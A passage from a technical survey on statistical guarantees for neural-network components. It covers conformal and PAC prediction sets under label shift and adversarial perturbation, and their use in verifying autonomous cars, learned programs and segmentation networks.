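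With K labels, this becomes a system of K linear equations, Cw = q. The entry C_ij is the share of all old examples that have the true label j and that the network labels i. The weight of label j is w_j, and q_i is the share of new inputs that the network labels i. In *PAC Prediction Sets Under Label Shift*, Si, Park and colleagues (2024) compute a confidence interval for each entry of C and q and carry the intervals through Gaussian elimination, the standard way to solve such equations. They then pass the resulting weight intervals to the rejection-sampling algorithm. With ten labels there are 110 intervals and one calibration step, so each gets δ/111. This gives a full PAC guarantee without the smoothness assumption. However, the equations must have a unique solution, which they don't if, for example, the network can't tell two labels apart.

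Si and colleagues tested the method on small photographs, chest X-rays, news articles and a health survey. In the survey, one of two labels rose from 6 to 36.4 percent of the data. Sets built without accounting for the shift, or for the uncertainty in the weights, exceeded the 10 percent error limit. The new method stayed within the limit in all experiments and usually returned smaller sets than calibration at ε/B. When the shift was small, with one of ten labels rising from 10 to 11.8 percent of the photographs, the two methods returned sets of about the same size.

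Gaussian elimination makes the intervals wider than necessary because the same uncertain number enters several steps of the calculation, and interval arithmetic lets it take a different value each time. Li, Han and Ma (2026), in *From Matrix Inversion to Constraints*, instead keep every combination of weights consistent with the original intervals and use linear programming to find the smallest and largest value of each weight. They prove that the resulting intervals are never wider than those from elimination, and they report smaller prediction sets on five datasets, including driving images. They also show that intervals are necessary, because sets based on a single estimate of the weights fell well short of their 90 percent coverage target with 100 old and 100 new examples.

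### New tasks

A company that has calibrated its car in many regions may want to enter another one without labelling thousands of local images. In the terms of Park, Lee and colleagues (2022), in *PAC Prediction Sets for Meta-Learning*, each region is a task. They add a third parameter α, the share of new tasks in which the miss rate may exceed ε:

Pr over calibration tasks { Pr over new tasks { miss rate ≤ ε } ≥ 1 − α } ≥ 1 − δ

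The algorithm uses the binomial tail twice. First it computes a threshold for each of N calibration tasks, with error level ε and failure probability α/2. Then it treats these N thresholds as scores and picks a high one, with error level α/2 and failure probability δ. In a new region, the company adapts the network with a few labelled images and uses the chosen threshold without further calibration.

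The method needs fewer labels but more tasks. For α = 0.1 and δ = 0.00001, it cannot produce a finite threshold with fewer than 225 tasks. Even at δ = 0.05 it needs 59, so a company that treats each of the 50 US states as one task doesn't have enough. The new region must also come from the same distribution as the calibration regions, so the guarantee doesn't cover Alaska if the company has only calibrated in warm places.

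In one experiment, Park and colleagues tested the method on tasks that each involved sorting photographs into five classes. They used 500 calibration tasks with 2,500 examples each, and 25 examples to adapt to each new task. The method kept the miss rate below 10 percent in at least 90 percent of new tasks, while pooling the calibration examples into one set did not. The 500 calibration tasks were combinations of only 16 classes, and the test tasks used 20 others. The tasks were therefore not truly independent draws from one distribution, but the limit still held.

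They also calibrated directly on 100 labelled examples from the new task and found the sets too large. This comparison is unfair to direct calibration. At ε = 0.1 and δ = 0.00001, 100 examples are too few to give a finite threshold, so the sets had to contain every label. The new method allows a failure probability of 0.1 for a new task, and at that level direct calibration could have permitted five misses on the same 100 examples.

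### Bounded adversarial changes

An attacker can alter an image slightly so that the network mislabels it. The importance weights above don't cover this unless the team already has examples of the attack. *Verifiably Robust Conformal Prediction* (Jeary, Hosseini and colleagues, 2024) describes two versions of a method that protects against every change up to a chosen distance r. The method uses a sound verifier to compute upper and lower limits on the network's outputs for all images within that distance.

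One version leaves the calibration unchanged. For a new image, it computes the lowest score each label could have within distance r and compares that score with T. The original image lies within r of the altered one, so the true label's lowest score is at most its score on the original. The set therefore contains the true label whenever an ordinary set for the original image would.

The other version runs the verifier on the calibration images, finds the highest score that each image's true label could have within distance r of that image, and chooses T from these scores. The car can then build its sets as usual, without the verifier.

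The paper gives only a marginal guarantee for both. But the arguments rely on comparing scores for one image at a time and hold for any T, so an engineer who chooses T with the binomial tail gets a PAC guarantee.

The tests below used a target miss rate of 10 percent. The attacker could change each image by a total distance of 0.03 for CIFAR-10 and 0.02 for the other two datasets.

| Method | CIFAR-10 (10 labels) | CIFAR-100 (100 labels) | TinyImageNet (200 labels) |
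|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary conformal set | 12.2%, 1.7 labels | 11.0%, 6.7 labels | 11.4%, 38.2 labels |
| Verifier in use | 1.4%, 4.5 labels | 2.9%, 22.5 labels | 4.2%, 72.5 labels |
| Verifier at calibration | 0.5%, 5.0 labels | 1.7%, 23.7 labels | 3.5%, 77.8 labels |

The robust sets are about two to three and a half times as large as the ordinary ones, and they prevent an increase of only one or two percentage points in the miss rate. However, the ordinary sets were tested against only one attack algorithm, and a better one might raise the miss rate further. In one task where a network predicted the rewards of simulated agents, a stronger attack raised the miss rate of ordinary intervals to 25.5 percent, while both robust versions stayed below 4 percent.

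The verifier took 0.5 seconds per image on the CIFAR-10 network and 7.2 seconds on the CIFAR-100 network, so it can't be run on every camera frame. For large networks, exact verifiers are too slow and approximate ones give bounds too loose to be useful. *Robust Conformal Prediction with a Single Binary Certificate* (2025) presents a method that needs only the network's outputs. *Efficient Robust Conformal Prediction via Lipschitz-Bounded Networks* (2025) uses networks whose outputs can change only by a limited amount when the input changes. It also offers a check that leaves the ordinary sets unchanged and uses extra labelled data to bound, with high probability, how far their coverage can fall under an attack of a given size. For verification, this check may be more useful than larger sets because it shows whether they are necessary.

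### Checks for the verifier

The repairs apply to changes the team has foreseen. Many guarantees fail for more ordinary reasons, such as how the data was collected.

Frames from the same video are not independent. Suppose a tenth of all videos show fog and the sets miss every fog frame, so the true miss rate is 10 percent. A team takes 100 frames from each of ten videos. With probability 0.9^10, or 35 percent, none of the ten shows fog, so the sets cover all 1,000 frames and appear perfect. With 1,000 independent frames, this would practically never happen. Signs of this problem are misses concentrated in a few videos, or a T that changes a lot when the team leaves one video out. The simplest fix is to take one random frame per video and let n be the number of videos. The 2020 object tracker would then have had at most 99 examples instead of more than 20,000, far too few for its ε of 0.01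 and δ of 0.00001. Training and calibration data should also not share videos.

When a calibration set has been reused, the miss rate is usually higher on fresh examples than on the calibration set, by more than chance can explain. The verifier should check whether anyone used the calibration examples to train the network, decide when to stop training, or choose between versions. Some reuse is valid. Park and colleagues use the same inputs to estimate the importance weights and choose T, and account for this by adding the two failure probabilities. A team may also calibrate a new network on old examples, as long as the earlier results did not influence the new network.

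If the prediction sets are larger than a team hoped, it might lower T, or try ε = 0.01, then 0.02, then 0.03, until the sets look good. The guarantee does not cover a T or ε chosen this way, and the verifier cannot detect the choice from the finished software. The verifier therefore needs a dated record of ε, δ, n and k from before the calibration. If the team planned to try several error levels, the record must also show how it divided δ among them.

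Calibration counts how often the prediction set misses the recorded label, which may be wrong. If a share η of the recorded labels is wrong, the set misses the true label with probability at most ε + η. With ε = 0.01 and η = 0.02, the limit is 0.03. Random mistakes mostly make the sets larger, since a wrong label tends to have a high score. Mistakes that the annotator and the network share are more dangerous. If both take a distant pedestrian for clear road, the score is low and calibration doesn't count a miss. Shared mistakes are especially likely if another network produced the labels. A second, more careful annotator can estimate η by relabeling a random sample. If a sample of 299 labels contains no errors, η is below 1 percent with 95 percent confidence.

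The component's actions can change its inputs. A car that brakes whenever "pedestrian" is in the set will take different pictures from the human-driven car that collected the calibration data. The input statistics then shift as soon as the component is in use, even if weather and roads stay the same. The team can collect calibration data with the whole system running, but a new T changes the car's behaviour again. Actions can also hide misses. If a hospital suppresses an alarm because the set contains only "false alarm", no nurse checks the patient and nobody records the true label.

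Monitoring a deployed system requires labels for a random sample of all inputs, including those the system suppressed or refused. Suppose a team labels 100 random images a week and raises an alarm at 11 or more misses. If the true miss rate is exactly 5 percent, a false alarm occurs in about 1 percent of weeks. If winter fog raises the miss rate to 21 percent, the chance of an alarm in the first week is more than 99 percent. But a rise to 7 percent triggers an alarm in only 9 percent of weeks, so small violations can go unnoticed for months unless the team also adds up the misses over longer periods.

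Some warning signs need no labels and can appear within hours, such as a growing share of fog images, more empty sets, or larger sets on average. If the network that distinguishes old inputs from new ones can reliably separate this week's images from the calibration images, the distribution has also changed. Only fresh labels can reveal a change in the correct label for the same image, for example when a city repaints its bus lanes and an old marking takes on a new meaning.

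## Verifying a system that contains the component

Proving that a car with a camera always brakes in time would require a mathematical definition of what each image shows, which nobody has. A prediction set removes the need for that definition. The verifier replaces the perception network with the assumption that the true value lies in the set, then proves that the car is safe for every value in the set. The car can then be unsafe only when the set does not contain the true value, and calibration limits how often that happens.

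### A car that brakes on an estimated distance

A car drives at 15 metres per second towards a stopped vehicle. A network uses camera images to estimate the distance to the vehicle ten times a second. The car brakes fully as soon as an estimate is 23 metres or less, and keeps braking until it stops. Each approach starts 96 metres away, so the network makes about 50 estimates before braking starts.

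Only overestimates can cause a collision here, so the score of an approach is the largest amount by which any estimate up to the start of braking exceeds the true distance. The team records 1,000 independent approaches with this controller and measures the true distances with a laser. For ε = 0.01 and δ = 0.05, the binomial tail permits four misses, so T is the fifth-highest score. If T is 2 metres, the prediction set for an estimate d̂ contains every distance of at least d̂ − 2.

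The proof assumes that all true distances in the approach lie in their sets:

1. If the car does not brake at some frame, the estimate is above 23 metres, so the true distance is above 21 metres.
2. The car travels 1.5 metres before the next frame, where it is still more than 19.5 metres away.
3. Braking at 6 metres per second squared takes 15²/(2 × 6) = 18.75 metres. If the car starts to brake at that next frame, it stops with more than 0.75 metres to spare.

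If the car never brakes, step 1 applies to every frame and the distance stays above 21 metres. A collision therefore requires a miss, which gives

Pr over Z { Pr over approaches { collision } ≤ 0.01 } ≥ 0.95

The proof holds for any T up to 2.75 metres. With T = 3, the car might start braking 18.5 metres away and hit the vehicle at 1.7 metres per second. The team would then have to improve the network or make the car brake earlier.

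The 1 percent covers only perception errors. On a wet road where the car can brake at 4 metres per second squared, stopping takes 28 metres and the conclusion is false however good the network is. One collision in 100 approaches is also far too many for a real car.

### How errors add over time

Suppose the team had calibrated on single frames, with a miss rate of 1 percent at each of the 50 frames in an approach. By the union bound, the probability that at least one of several events occurs is at most the sum of their probabilities. This guarantees only that the probability of at least one miss during an approach is at most 50 × 1 = 50 percent.

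The true share of approaches with at least one miss could be as low as 1 percent, if the same approaches have misses at every frame, or as high as 50 percent, if no approach has more than one miss. If misses were independent, it would be 39.5 percent. Misses probably cluster in neighbouring frames, but the verifier can't assume this.

To guarantee at most 1 percent error per approach from single frames, the team has to calibrate at ε = 0.0002. At δ = 0.05, this requires one random frame from each of at least 14,978 approaches. Scoring each approach by its worst frame gives the 1 percent bound directly and requires only 299 approaches. Park and colleagues calibrated on whole paths of the half-cheetah for the same reason.

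The worst of 50 errors is larger than a typical one, so T rises. If the errors were independent and normally distributed with a standard deviation of 0.5 metres, T would rise from 1.16 to 1.77 metres. The car would have to brake only about 0.6 metres earlier to reduce the bound from 50 percent to 1 percent.

### How errors add over components

A real car also needs the speed of the vehicle ahead and the grip of the road. If the safety proof uses prediction sets from m components, it can fail when any of the sets misses, and each calibration can also produce a bad threshold. With error levels ε_1 to ε_m and failure probabilities δ_1 to δ_m, the system-level guarantee is

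Pr over Z { Pr over runs { unsafe } ≤ ε_1 + … + ε_m } ≥ 1 − (δ_1 + … + δ_m)

Splitting a total of ε = 0.01 and δ = 0.05 equally among three components gives each one ε = 0.0033 and δ = 0.0167. This raises the minimum number of calibration approaches from 299 to 1,227. All three components can use the same approaches because the union bound does not require independent failures.

A joint score avoids the division. The team divides each component's error by a scale fixed in advance and scores the approach by the largest of the three ratios. One threshold then covers all three components, and 299 approaches are again enough to make it finite. A poor choice of scales only makes some sets larger than necessary.

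### Error bounds that depend on the state

A single threshold for a whole run has to allow for the states where perception is worst. Cameras blur at high speed, for example, and laser pulses reflect badly at some angles. Waite, Geng and colleagues (2025), in *State-Dependent Conformal Perception Bounds for Neuro-Symbolic Verification of Autonomous Systems*, split the possible states into regions and calibrate an error bound for each.

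They describe the system by its state x_k at step k, such as its position and speed:

x_{k+1} = f(x_k, u_k),  y_k = g(x_k) + v_k,  u_k = h(y_k)

The network should return g(x_k), such as the position, but it returns y_k, which contains an error v_k. The controller h turns y_k into an action u_k, and the known equations of motion f give the next state. The camera and the network affect the analysis only through v_k.

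For each region, the score of a run is the largest error that occurs while the state is in that region. Each of the M regions gets an error level of ε/M, and calibration gives a bound η_i on the score for region i. By the union bound, with probability at least 1 − ε, every error in a run is within the bound for the region where it occurs. This divides ε by the number of regions, which is at most seven in the paper, instead of by the 90 time steps.

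Reachability analysis then computes, step by step, a set that contains every state the system could be in. For each state in the current set, it computes the actions and next states that could result from any error between −η_i and η_i. The region depends on the true state, which the analysis tracks, so the controller doesn't have to know the region. As with the braking car, a run can leave the computed sets only if some earlier error exceeded its bound, so the sets contain the whole run with probability at least 1 − ε.

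With more regions, the bounds can follow the errors more closely, but each region gets a smaller share of ε, which raises its bound. Waite and colleagues search for boundaries that make the bounds small in frequently visited regions and at early steps. They weight step t by 0.9^t because early uncertainty grows through the rest of the run. A genetic algorithm keeps the better half of the candidate partitions, combines them and changes some boundaries at random. The search uses 500 runs, and 1,500 other runs set the bounds, so the search does not invalidate the calibration.

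The test system is a simulated car that is too weak to climb a hill directly and first has to gain momentum on the opposite slope. The network estimates the car's position (between −1.2 and 0.6) from a blurred image, and the controller receives the exact speed. The table gives the widest reachable set over 90 steps at ε = 0.05. The method with one bound per time step, from Cleaveland and colleagues (2024), was the state of the art.

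| Error bounds | Widest reachable set | Average computing time |
|---|---|---|
| One for all states | 0.939 | 1,066 s |
| One per time step | 0.225 | 1,044 s |
| 2 regions | 0.456 | 2,405 s |
| 3 regions | 0.203 | 2,084 s |
| 7 regions | 0.115 | 5,249 s |

With one bound for all states, the set grows to cover half of all possible positions, which makes it useless. Splitting the states into seven regions produces a set half as wide as the time-based method's, but takes five times as long.

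These figures are for cars that start between −0.51 and −0.49, a fifth of the range used for calibration. A 5 percent failure rate over the full range allows up to 25 percent within that fifth, so the guarantee for these starts alone falls from 95 to 75 percent. Waite and colleagues also use seven regions to compute the reachable sets for the full range, and these sets are narrower than the time-based ones at every step.

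### Branch merging and the racing car

When a reachable set crosses a region boundary, the analysis splits into a separate branch for each error bound. It also splits when the controller might take either of two very different actions, and the number of branches can grow exponentially. The February method removes branches that lie entirely inside others. With seven regions, this cut the computing time from 11,605 to 5,249 seconds without enlarging the sets.

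In a December extension, *Statistical-Symbolic Verification of Perception-Based Autonomous Systems using State-Dependent Conformal Prediction*, Geng, Waite and colleagues (2025) go further and merge branches that are merely close together. If a step has more branches than a chosen limit, the algorithm groups them by the distance between their centres and replaces each group with one set that contains all its members. Each set is a polynomial plus an interval for the remaining error. The merged set uses the average of the group's polynomials and an interval wide enough to cover every branch. Merging can add states that no run would reach, so a proof may fail unnecessarily, but it can't make an unsafe system appear safe.

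The extension also allows regions in several dimensions, and each region can have its own error level ε_i as long as the levels add up to ε. A region with a few very large errors may benefit from a larger share of ε, since allowing one more miss there can lower its bound a lot.

Geng and colleagues tested this on a one-tenth-scale racing car that turns a corner in a corridor. A network and a filter estimate the car's heading and position from 21 laser distance measurements, and the controller always steers fully left or fully right. They used 1,000 runs to choose the regions, 1,000 to calibrate and 2,000 to test. Each run had 50 steps of 0.1 seconds. The table shows how the branch limit affects the result with nine regions.

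| Branches allowed per step | Reachable area | Verified distance from the walls | Computing time |
|---|---|---|---|
| 25 | 3.885 m² | 8.99 cm | 49 h |
| 50 | 3.063 m² | 19.92 cm | 74 h |
| 100 | 2.614 m² | 20.95 cm | 109 h |
| 300 | 2.456 m² | 20.95 cm | 213 h |
| 500 | 2.446 m² | 20.95 cm | 336 h |

The car comes closest to a wall just after the corner, before most of the branches appear. Beyond 100 branches, the extra computation shrinks only the later sets, which don't affect the verified distance.

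For the racing car, state-based bounds had only a small advantage over time-based bounds. The best time-based area was 2.469 square metres, compared with 2.456 for the state-based bounds, and the best time-based verified distance was 19.99 centimetres. The difference may be small because every run reaches the difficult corner at about the same time, so time-based bounds capture most of the corner's effect. However, the state-based bounds held in 97.5 percent of test runs, compared with 94.6 percent for the time-based bounds with the smallest area.

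The improvement was clearer for the car on the hill. With seven regions, the widths over all 90 steps added up to 4.36, compared with 5.51 for the best time-based version, but the computation took 256 hours instead of 48. With two regions, the widths added up to more than 9.

### Marginal bounds and how to make them PAC

Both papers set each bound at the ⌈(n + 1)(1 − ε_i)⌉th lowest score, without a δ, so their guarantees are marginal. If ε is split into seven equal shares and all 1,500 runs pass through a region, this rule leaves nine runs above that region's bound. The true miss rate in the region then exceeds its share of ε for 37 percent of calibration samples.

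The reachability proof works with any valid error bound, so a team can get a PAC guarantee by using the binomial tail to choose each η_i and dividing δ among the regions. At δ = 0.05, the number of permitted misses falls from nine to three. For the racing car, with δ divided into nine equal shares and 1,000 runs, the number falls from four to zero, so every bound would have to be the largest error seen in calibration. In both cases, the reachable sets would be larger than the published ones.

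*Formal Verification and Control with Conformal Prediction*, by Lindemann and Deshmukh, presents Vovk's shortcut formula for a PAC guarantee. The formula gives no finite bound for the seven regions here, because it subtracts 4 percentage points from a share of 0.7 percent.

### Programs with learned parts

The same argument applies to ordinary software that calls a neural network. In *statistical sketching*, a programmer writes a program with gaps for thresholds and states next to each gap which property must hold and how often. *Synthesizing Machine Learning Programs with PAC Guarantees via Statistical Sketching* (Bastani, 2021) uses the binomial tail to choose a threshold for each gap. For a program that detects people, the property could be that it returns "true" for at least 95 percent of the images that show a person. The algorithm looks for the strictest threshold that meets this requirement.

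As with the missed strokes, the programmer must choose whether to limit the rate of misses among images that show a person or among all images. If few images show a person, a limit over all images allows the system to miss a large share of them.

Bastani also generates whole programs. A search first finds a program that fits a few examples when it receives the correct labels. The algorithm then counts how often each uncertain part runs and divides ε accordingly. If part j runs c_j times, the condition is

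c_1 ε_1 + c_2 ε_2 + … ≤ ε

Suppose a program reads a handwritten whole number and up to three other handwritten numbers, then adds up those that are at least as large as the first. It has three uncertain parts, one for each kind of reading and one for the comparison, and each runs up to three times. Dividing ε = 0.05 equally among the nine possible runs gives each part its own ε of 0.05/9, or about 0.0056. If each of the three readings is off by at most 2, their sum is off by at most 6. When a part is too uncertain, the program returns "unknown".

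If the lists have no known maximum length, the algorithm can calibrate a maximum by treating length as a score. This uses part of ε. Bastani also divides δ by the number of calls, which is more cautious than necessary when all calls share one threshold, because the team calibrates it only once.

The experiments with handwritten digits used ε = δ = 0.05 and lists of up to three images. Across 20 combinations of task and program type, no program failed on more than 2.6 percent of inputs. The programs returned "unknown" for 1.6 percent of inputs on average, compared with 13.4 percent when every part got an equal share of ε and 41.5 percent when the thresholds allowed no calibration misses. Results on street photographs and similar images were much worse. Even with ε = δ = 0.2, a program that looked for people near a car met its specification but returned "unknown" 90 percent of the time, which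 made it practically useless.

Sketching can also make a program faster. A small network screens each image and passes it to a large, slow one only if the image might show the object. The combined program was more than four times as fast as the large network alone. The small network's guarantee limits how often it rejects an image that the large network would have accepted, so its calibration data doesn't need human labels. But the misses of the two networks can still add up.

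### Running a program on sets

A program can also accept prediction sets directly. *Active Learning for Neurosymbolic Program Synthesis* (Barnaby, Chen and colleagues, 2025) uses a *conformal semantics* for neurosymbolic programs, which combine neural networks with ordinary code. Under this semantics, each network returns a set of labels, and the program returns every output that some combination of those labels would produce.

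In their example, a program counts the entries above 5 in a handwritten ledger. The networks return the sets {3}, {0, 8}, {6, 9} and {7} for four digits. The count is 2 if the second digit is 0 and 3 if it is 8, so the output set is {2, 3}. The uncertainty about the third digit has no effect, because 6 and 9 are both above 5. If all four sets contain the true digits, the output set contains the true count. If each digit's set misses the true digit 1 percent of the time, the output set misses the true count at most 4 percent of the time.

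The output set can be enough for a decision even when it contains several values. If an auditor must review every ledger with two or more entries above 5, both counts lead to a review, whereas an output of "unknown" would not show whether one was needed. The method also tracks repeated uses of the same image, so subtracting the second digit from itself gives only 0. Treating the two uses separately would also give −8 and 8.

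The number of combinations grows quickly. Five images with four possible labels each give 1,024. Barnaby and colleagues reduce this number by working backwards from a known output and deleting labels that could not have produced it.

One paper uses prediction sets to find the program a user wants from examples. A network error can make the right program look wrong, and earlier methods then discard it. The paper's tool asks the user about uncertain labels and outputs. It found the right program in 98 percent of 112 tasks, compared with at most 65 percent for earlier methods. This is evidence that the sets are useful, but the paper takes their coverage from earlier work and does not test it. For a PAC guarantee on the program's output, a team still has to calibrate each network with the binomial tail and divide ε and δ.

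### The controller changes the data

Because the controller affects which images the network receives, both papers on state-dependent bounds generate all their runs with the controller they verify. Waite and colleagues leave data from other controllers to future work, and neither paper tests whether the bounds still hold if the controller changes. Their blurred images differ from the network's training data, but the calibration and test runs have the same blur.

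The effect can be large. Suppose the braking car's team calibrates on approaches by human drivers, who usually slow down early. In 2 percent of these approaches, the car is still at full speed within 25 metres of the obstacle, and blur then causes a miss 40 percent of the time. The overall miss rate is therefore 0.8 percent, which satisfies ε = 0.01. Under the automatic controller, the car is always at full speed at that distance, so the miss rate is 40 percent with the same network on the same roads.

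Reweighting the old runs rarely solves this, because the weights multiply across time steps. If the new controller makes some action 1.1 times as likely at each of 50 steps, a run can become 1.1^50 = 117 times as likely. Calibrating at ε/117 would take about 35,000 approaches. If the new controller takes actions that the old one never took, reweighting can't help.

It is safer to finalize the controller, record runs with it, and calibrate before attempting the proof. Waite, Geng and colleagues follow this order, and they use their error bounds in the proof but not in the controller. If the proof fails and the team changes the controller, the team generally needs to record new runs. A team that plans up to five attempts can split a total δ of 0.05 equally among them. Each attempt then gets 0.01, which raises the minimum number of approaches per attempt from 299 to 459.

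The braking car allows one exception, because it drives identically until it brakes, wherever the brake point is. If calibration gives T = 3 and the proof fails at 23 metres, the team can move the brake point out to 23.25 metres and keep T, because the car only skips some of the frames it was calibrated on. The team can't keep T if it moves the brake point closer, even when the arithmetic would work, as it would at 22.25 metres with T = 2. The car would then rely on estimates from frames that came after braking in the calibration runs, and the scores don't include the errors in those estimates. So a team that may want to adjust the brake point should record its approaches with the closest brake point it would consider.

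## Verifying a network by sampling its inputs

The braking car needed a prediction set because its safety proof had to allow for every distance the camera might have misjudged. Teams often have the simpler question of how frequently a finished network violates a stated property, such as "random noise does not change the label". A holdout test can bound that rate by counting violations on sampled inputs, provided the team fixes the network, the property and the input distribution before sampling.

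Sampling takes little effort when a program can check the property. To test whether noise changes a label, the team only has to run the network twice, so it can test millions of samples. Checking whether the network labels a new photograph correctly usually requires a human annotator, so each sample takes as much work as a calibration example.

### From a count of failures to an upper limit

Suppose the network fails at an unknown rate p, and the team sees k failures in n independent draws. The binomial tail F(k; p) is the probability of k or fewer failures in those draws.

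In calibration, the user fixes the rate at ε and looks for k. Here the team knows k and looks for the rate. With one failure in 100 draws, F is 19 percent at p = 0.03, 8.7 percent at p = 0.04 and 3.7 percent at p = 0.05. The higher the true rate, the less likely such a low count becomes. The Clopper-Pearson upper limit U is the rate at which F(k; U) = δ. For one failure in 100 and δ = 0.05, that means solving

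(1 − U)^100 + 100 U (1 − U)^99 = 0.05

which gives U = 4.66 percent.

The limit U falls below the true rate p with probability at most δ. Since F decreases as the rate rises, U is below p only if F(k; p) < δ. Let k* be the largest count for which F(k*; p) < δ. Then U is below p only if the team sees k* or fewer failures, which happens with probability F(k*; p) < δ.

If none of the n sampled inputs causes a failure, the upper bound U on the failure rate is about 3/n at 95 percent confidence. Certifying a failure rate of at most one in a million requires 2,995,731 draws without a failure. Allowing one failure raises the requirement to about 4.7 million draws, and allowing two raises it to 6.3 million.

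The team has to choose among these tests in advance. Suppose it plans for 3 million draws, sees one failure, and continues to 4.7 million to try to pass the second test. A network that fails on exactly one in a million inputs would then have a 7.6 percent chance of passing at one stage or the other, although the team would report 5 percent.

To pass reliably, a network also has to fail far less often than the limit allows. A network that fails once in 10 million draws has a 74 percent chance of passing the test of 3 million draws. For a 95 percent chance, it can fail no more than about once in 58 million draws.

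### Exact bound or Hoeffding's

Many papers use Hoeffding's inequality instead. The table compares the exact limit with both forms from the hospital example, at δ = 0.05.

| Failures | Draws | Clopper-Pearson | Hoeffding, simple form | Hoeffding, sharper form |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 100 | 2.95% | 12.2% | 2.95% |
| 1 | 100 | 4.66% | 13.2% | 5.6% |
| 100 | 10,000 | 1.18% | 2.22% | 1.26% |

Like the VC bound, the simple form adds the same margin at every failure rate, which makes it impractical for rare failures. Certifying a failure rate of at most one in a million would require 1.5 trillion draws without a failure. The sharper form matches the exact limit when there are no failures and is slightly looser otherwise.

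### What the draws represent

The same failure count can support different claims, depending on where the inputs come from. If a team adds random noise to one photograph of a pedestrian, the limit applies only to noisy copies of that photograph. A failure rate of one in a million on those copies is therefore no evidence that the car mislabels only one image in a million on the road. If the team draws images from ordinary driving, the limit applies to average driving under those conditions, and it fails under the same changes of weather or region as a calibrated prediction set. RF-ProVe samples from boxes in the input space, so its limit applies to a share of each box's volume.

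### SAVER: testing a set of acceptable outputs

*SAVER* (Sivaramakrishnan, Pilipovsky and colleagues, 2024) presents a toolbox for properties of the form "the output lies in this set". The user supplies sampled outputs, and the toolbox scores each by its signed distance from the edge of the acceptable set, which is negative for outputs inside. If the set is too small for the required probability, the toolbox expands it by a distance T. If the set is larger than necessary, T is negative and the set shrinks.

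The toolbox has two methods for choosing the sample size. The first uses the Dvoretzky-Kiefer-Wolfowitz inequality, which limits the error of the whole observed distribution of scores at once. For an error of at most γ, it requires

n ≥ ln(2/δ) / (2γ²)

The second comes from scenario optimisation. It sets T to the highest score in the sample and requires

n ≥ 1.58 (ln(1/δ) + 1) / ε

In the first example, a small network receives inputs from a distribution with very frequent extreme values, and its output should lie within 20,000 units of the origin with probability 0.999. With δ = 0.001 and γ = 0.001, the first method needs 3,800,452 samples and the second needs 12,510. Both confirm the property. When used to shrink the set, the first method returns a radius of 767 and the second returns 16,221.

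Setting T to the highest score is the same as calibrating with k = 0, so the binomial tail applies here too. By that calculation, 6,905 samples would have been enough, and with 12,510 samples the set could have left out two outputs.

The set with radius 767 is much smaller, but its guarantee is weaker. It leaves out 0.1 percent of the sampled outputs, and the inequality allows an error of another 0.1 percentage points, so the proven probability is 0.998 instead of 0.999. If the team used the binomial tail instead, it could leave out about 3,600 of the 3.8 million outputs and keep the 0.999 guarantee, with a radius of roughly 800.

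This difference is larger in another example, where a network steers a simulated aircraft along a runway using noisy camera images. The aircraft starts 5 metres off the centreline and should be within 1 metre of it after 100 metres, with probability 0.9. Sivaramakrishnan and colleagues ran the simulator 381 times in two hours, and the aircraft did not meet the requirement. The first method expands the limit to 1.9 metres and the second to 2.25 metres. But the first method uses γ = 0.1, so it proves the 1.9-metre limit only with probability 0.8.

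Both methods give a statistical statement about the chosen input distribution. Neither bounds the worst output the network can produce.

### Segmentation networks

A segmentation network labels every pixel of an image, for example as road, car or pavement. With 12 possible labels, it returns about 8.3 million numbers for a street photograph of 720 by 960 pixels. Bounding each number separately and adding up the failure rates would give a useless guarantee.

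Hashemi, Sasaki and colleagues (2025), in *Probabilistic Robustness Analysis in High Dimensional Space*, use one joint score instead. They sample perturbations of a single image, such as slight darkening of randomly chosen bright pixels, and run the network on each. In their basic version, as with the car's components, a run's score is its largest scaled deviation from the average, and one threshold T gives a box for all 8.3 million numbers.

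A box fits poorly if the numbers vary together, as neighbouring pixels do. The improved version first finds the few directions in which the outputs vary most. It encloses a separate set of training outputs in the smallest convex shape along those directions, then replaces each new output with the nearest point in that shape. The score now measures only the replacement error. The final set is the convex shape, enlarged by a box to account for this error.

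The method uses this set to compute a range of values for each label at each pixel. If the original label's lowest value is above the highest value of every other label, the method marks the pixel as robust. If the ranges overlap, it marks the pixel as unknown.

With n = 8,000 and one permitted miss, the binomial tail at ε = 0.001 is 0.003, so with 99.7 percent confidence, at least 99.9 percent of random perturbations of that image leave the labels of all robust pixels unchanged. The street-scene network has 12.5 million parameters, and the analysis took 18 minutes on average. Two sound verifiers, α,β-CROWN and NNV, ran out of memory on this network and two medical networks, on a machine with 512 gigabytes.

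To test how conservative the sets were, Hashemi and colleagues drew another million perturbations of one street image. The outputs fell outside their computed ranges about three times in a million, far less often than the permitted one in a thousand. The observed ranges were about half as wide in total as the computed ones, so some pixels marked unknown may be robust.

The paper defines a robust pixel as one whose label stays the same under every perturbation, and it describes the perturbations as adversarial. However, the guarantee holds only for perturbations drawn at random from the same distribution as the calibration sample, so it does not cover someone who chooses the worst perturbation.

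### Failures too rare to sample directly

In *Certifying Global Robustness for Deep Neural Networks*, Li, Zhao and colleagues (2024) use a method called ACE to estimate the share of images whose local risk is at most a threshold t. The local risk of an image is the share of perturbations, up to a fixed size, that change its label. A program that generates handwritten characters supplies the images.

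For t = 10^−10, plain sampling would need about ten billion perturbations of a single image to see one failure on average. Multilevel splitting reaches such rare events in stages:

1. Draw 200 perturbations and compute by how much the best wrong label leads the original one. This lead is negative as long as the label holds.
2. Find the level that the top 20 exceed, and discard the other 180.
3. Copy the survivors and change the copies at random, rejecting any change that falls below the level, until there are 200 again.
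4. Repeat until the level reaches zero.

Each round reaches probabilities ten times smaller, so ten rounds reach 10^−10 with roughly 20,000 runs of the network. That is still slow for hundreds of images, so ACE uses splitting on only some of them. For the rest, it uses a linear model, fitted to the splitting results, that predicts the logarithm of the local risk from the mean and spread of the lead under 200 random perturbations.

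The table shows the estimated share of images with a local risk of at most t, with the standard deviation over 30 repetitions.

| Method | Images | Time | t = 10^−5 | t = 10^−10 | t = 10^−15 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain sampling | 25 | 7,357 s | 96.7 ± 4.5% | none found | none found |
| Splitting only | 70 | 7,262 s | 94.9 ± 2.7% | 87.6 ± 3.5% | 76.4 ± 4.7% |
| ACE, splitting on 60 images | 800 | 6,878 s | 95.0 ± 0.4% | 86.4 ± 0.9% | 73.5 ± 2.8% |

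"None found" means that plain sampling produced no failures from which to estimate these risks.

ACE's small deviations show that its answers are stable, but not that they are correct. If the straight line is wrong in the same direction every time, all 30 repetitions share the error. The paper uses Hoeffding's inequality to derive a PAC guarantee for plain sampling but has no such bound for the line, so ACE's curve is a statistical estimate without a guarantee.

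### What an attacker can find

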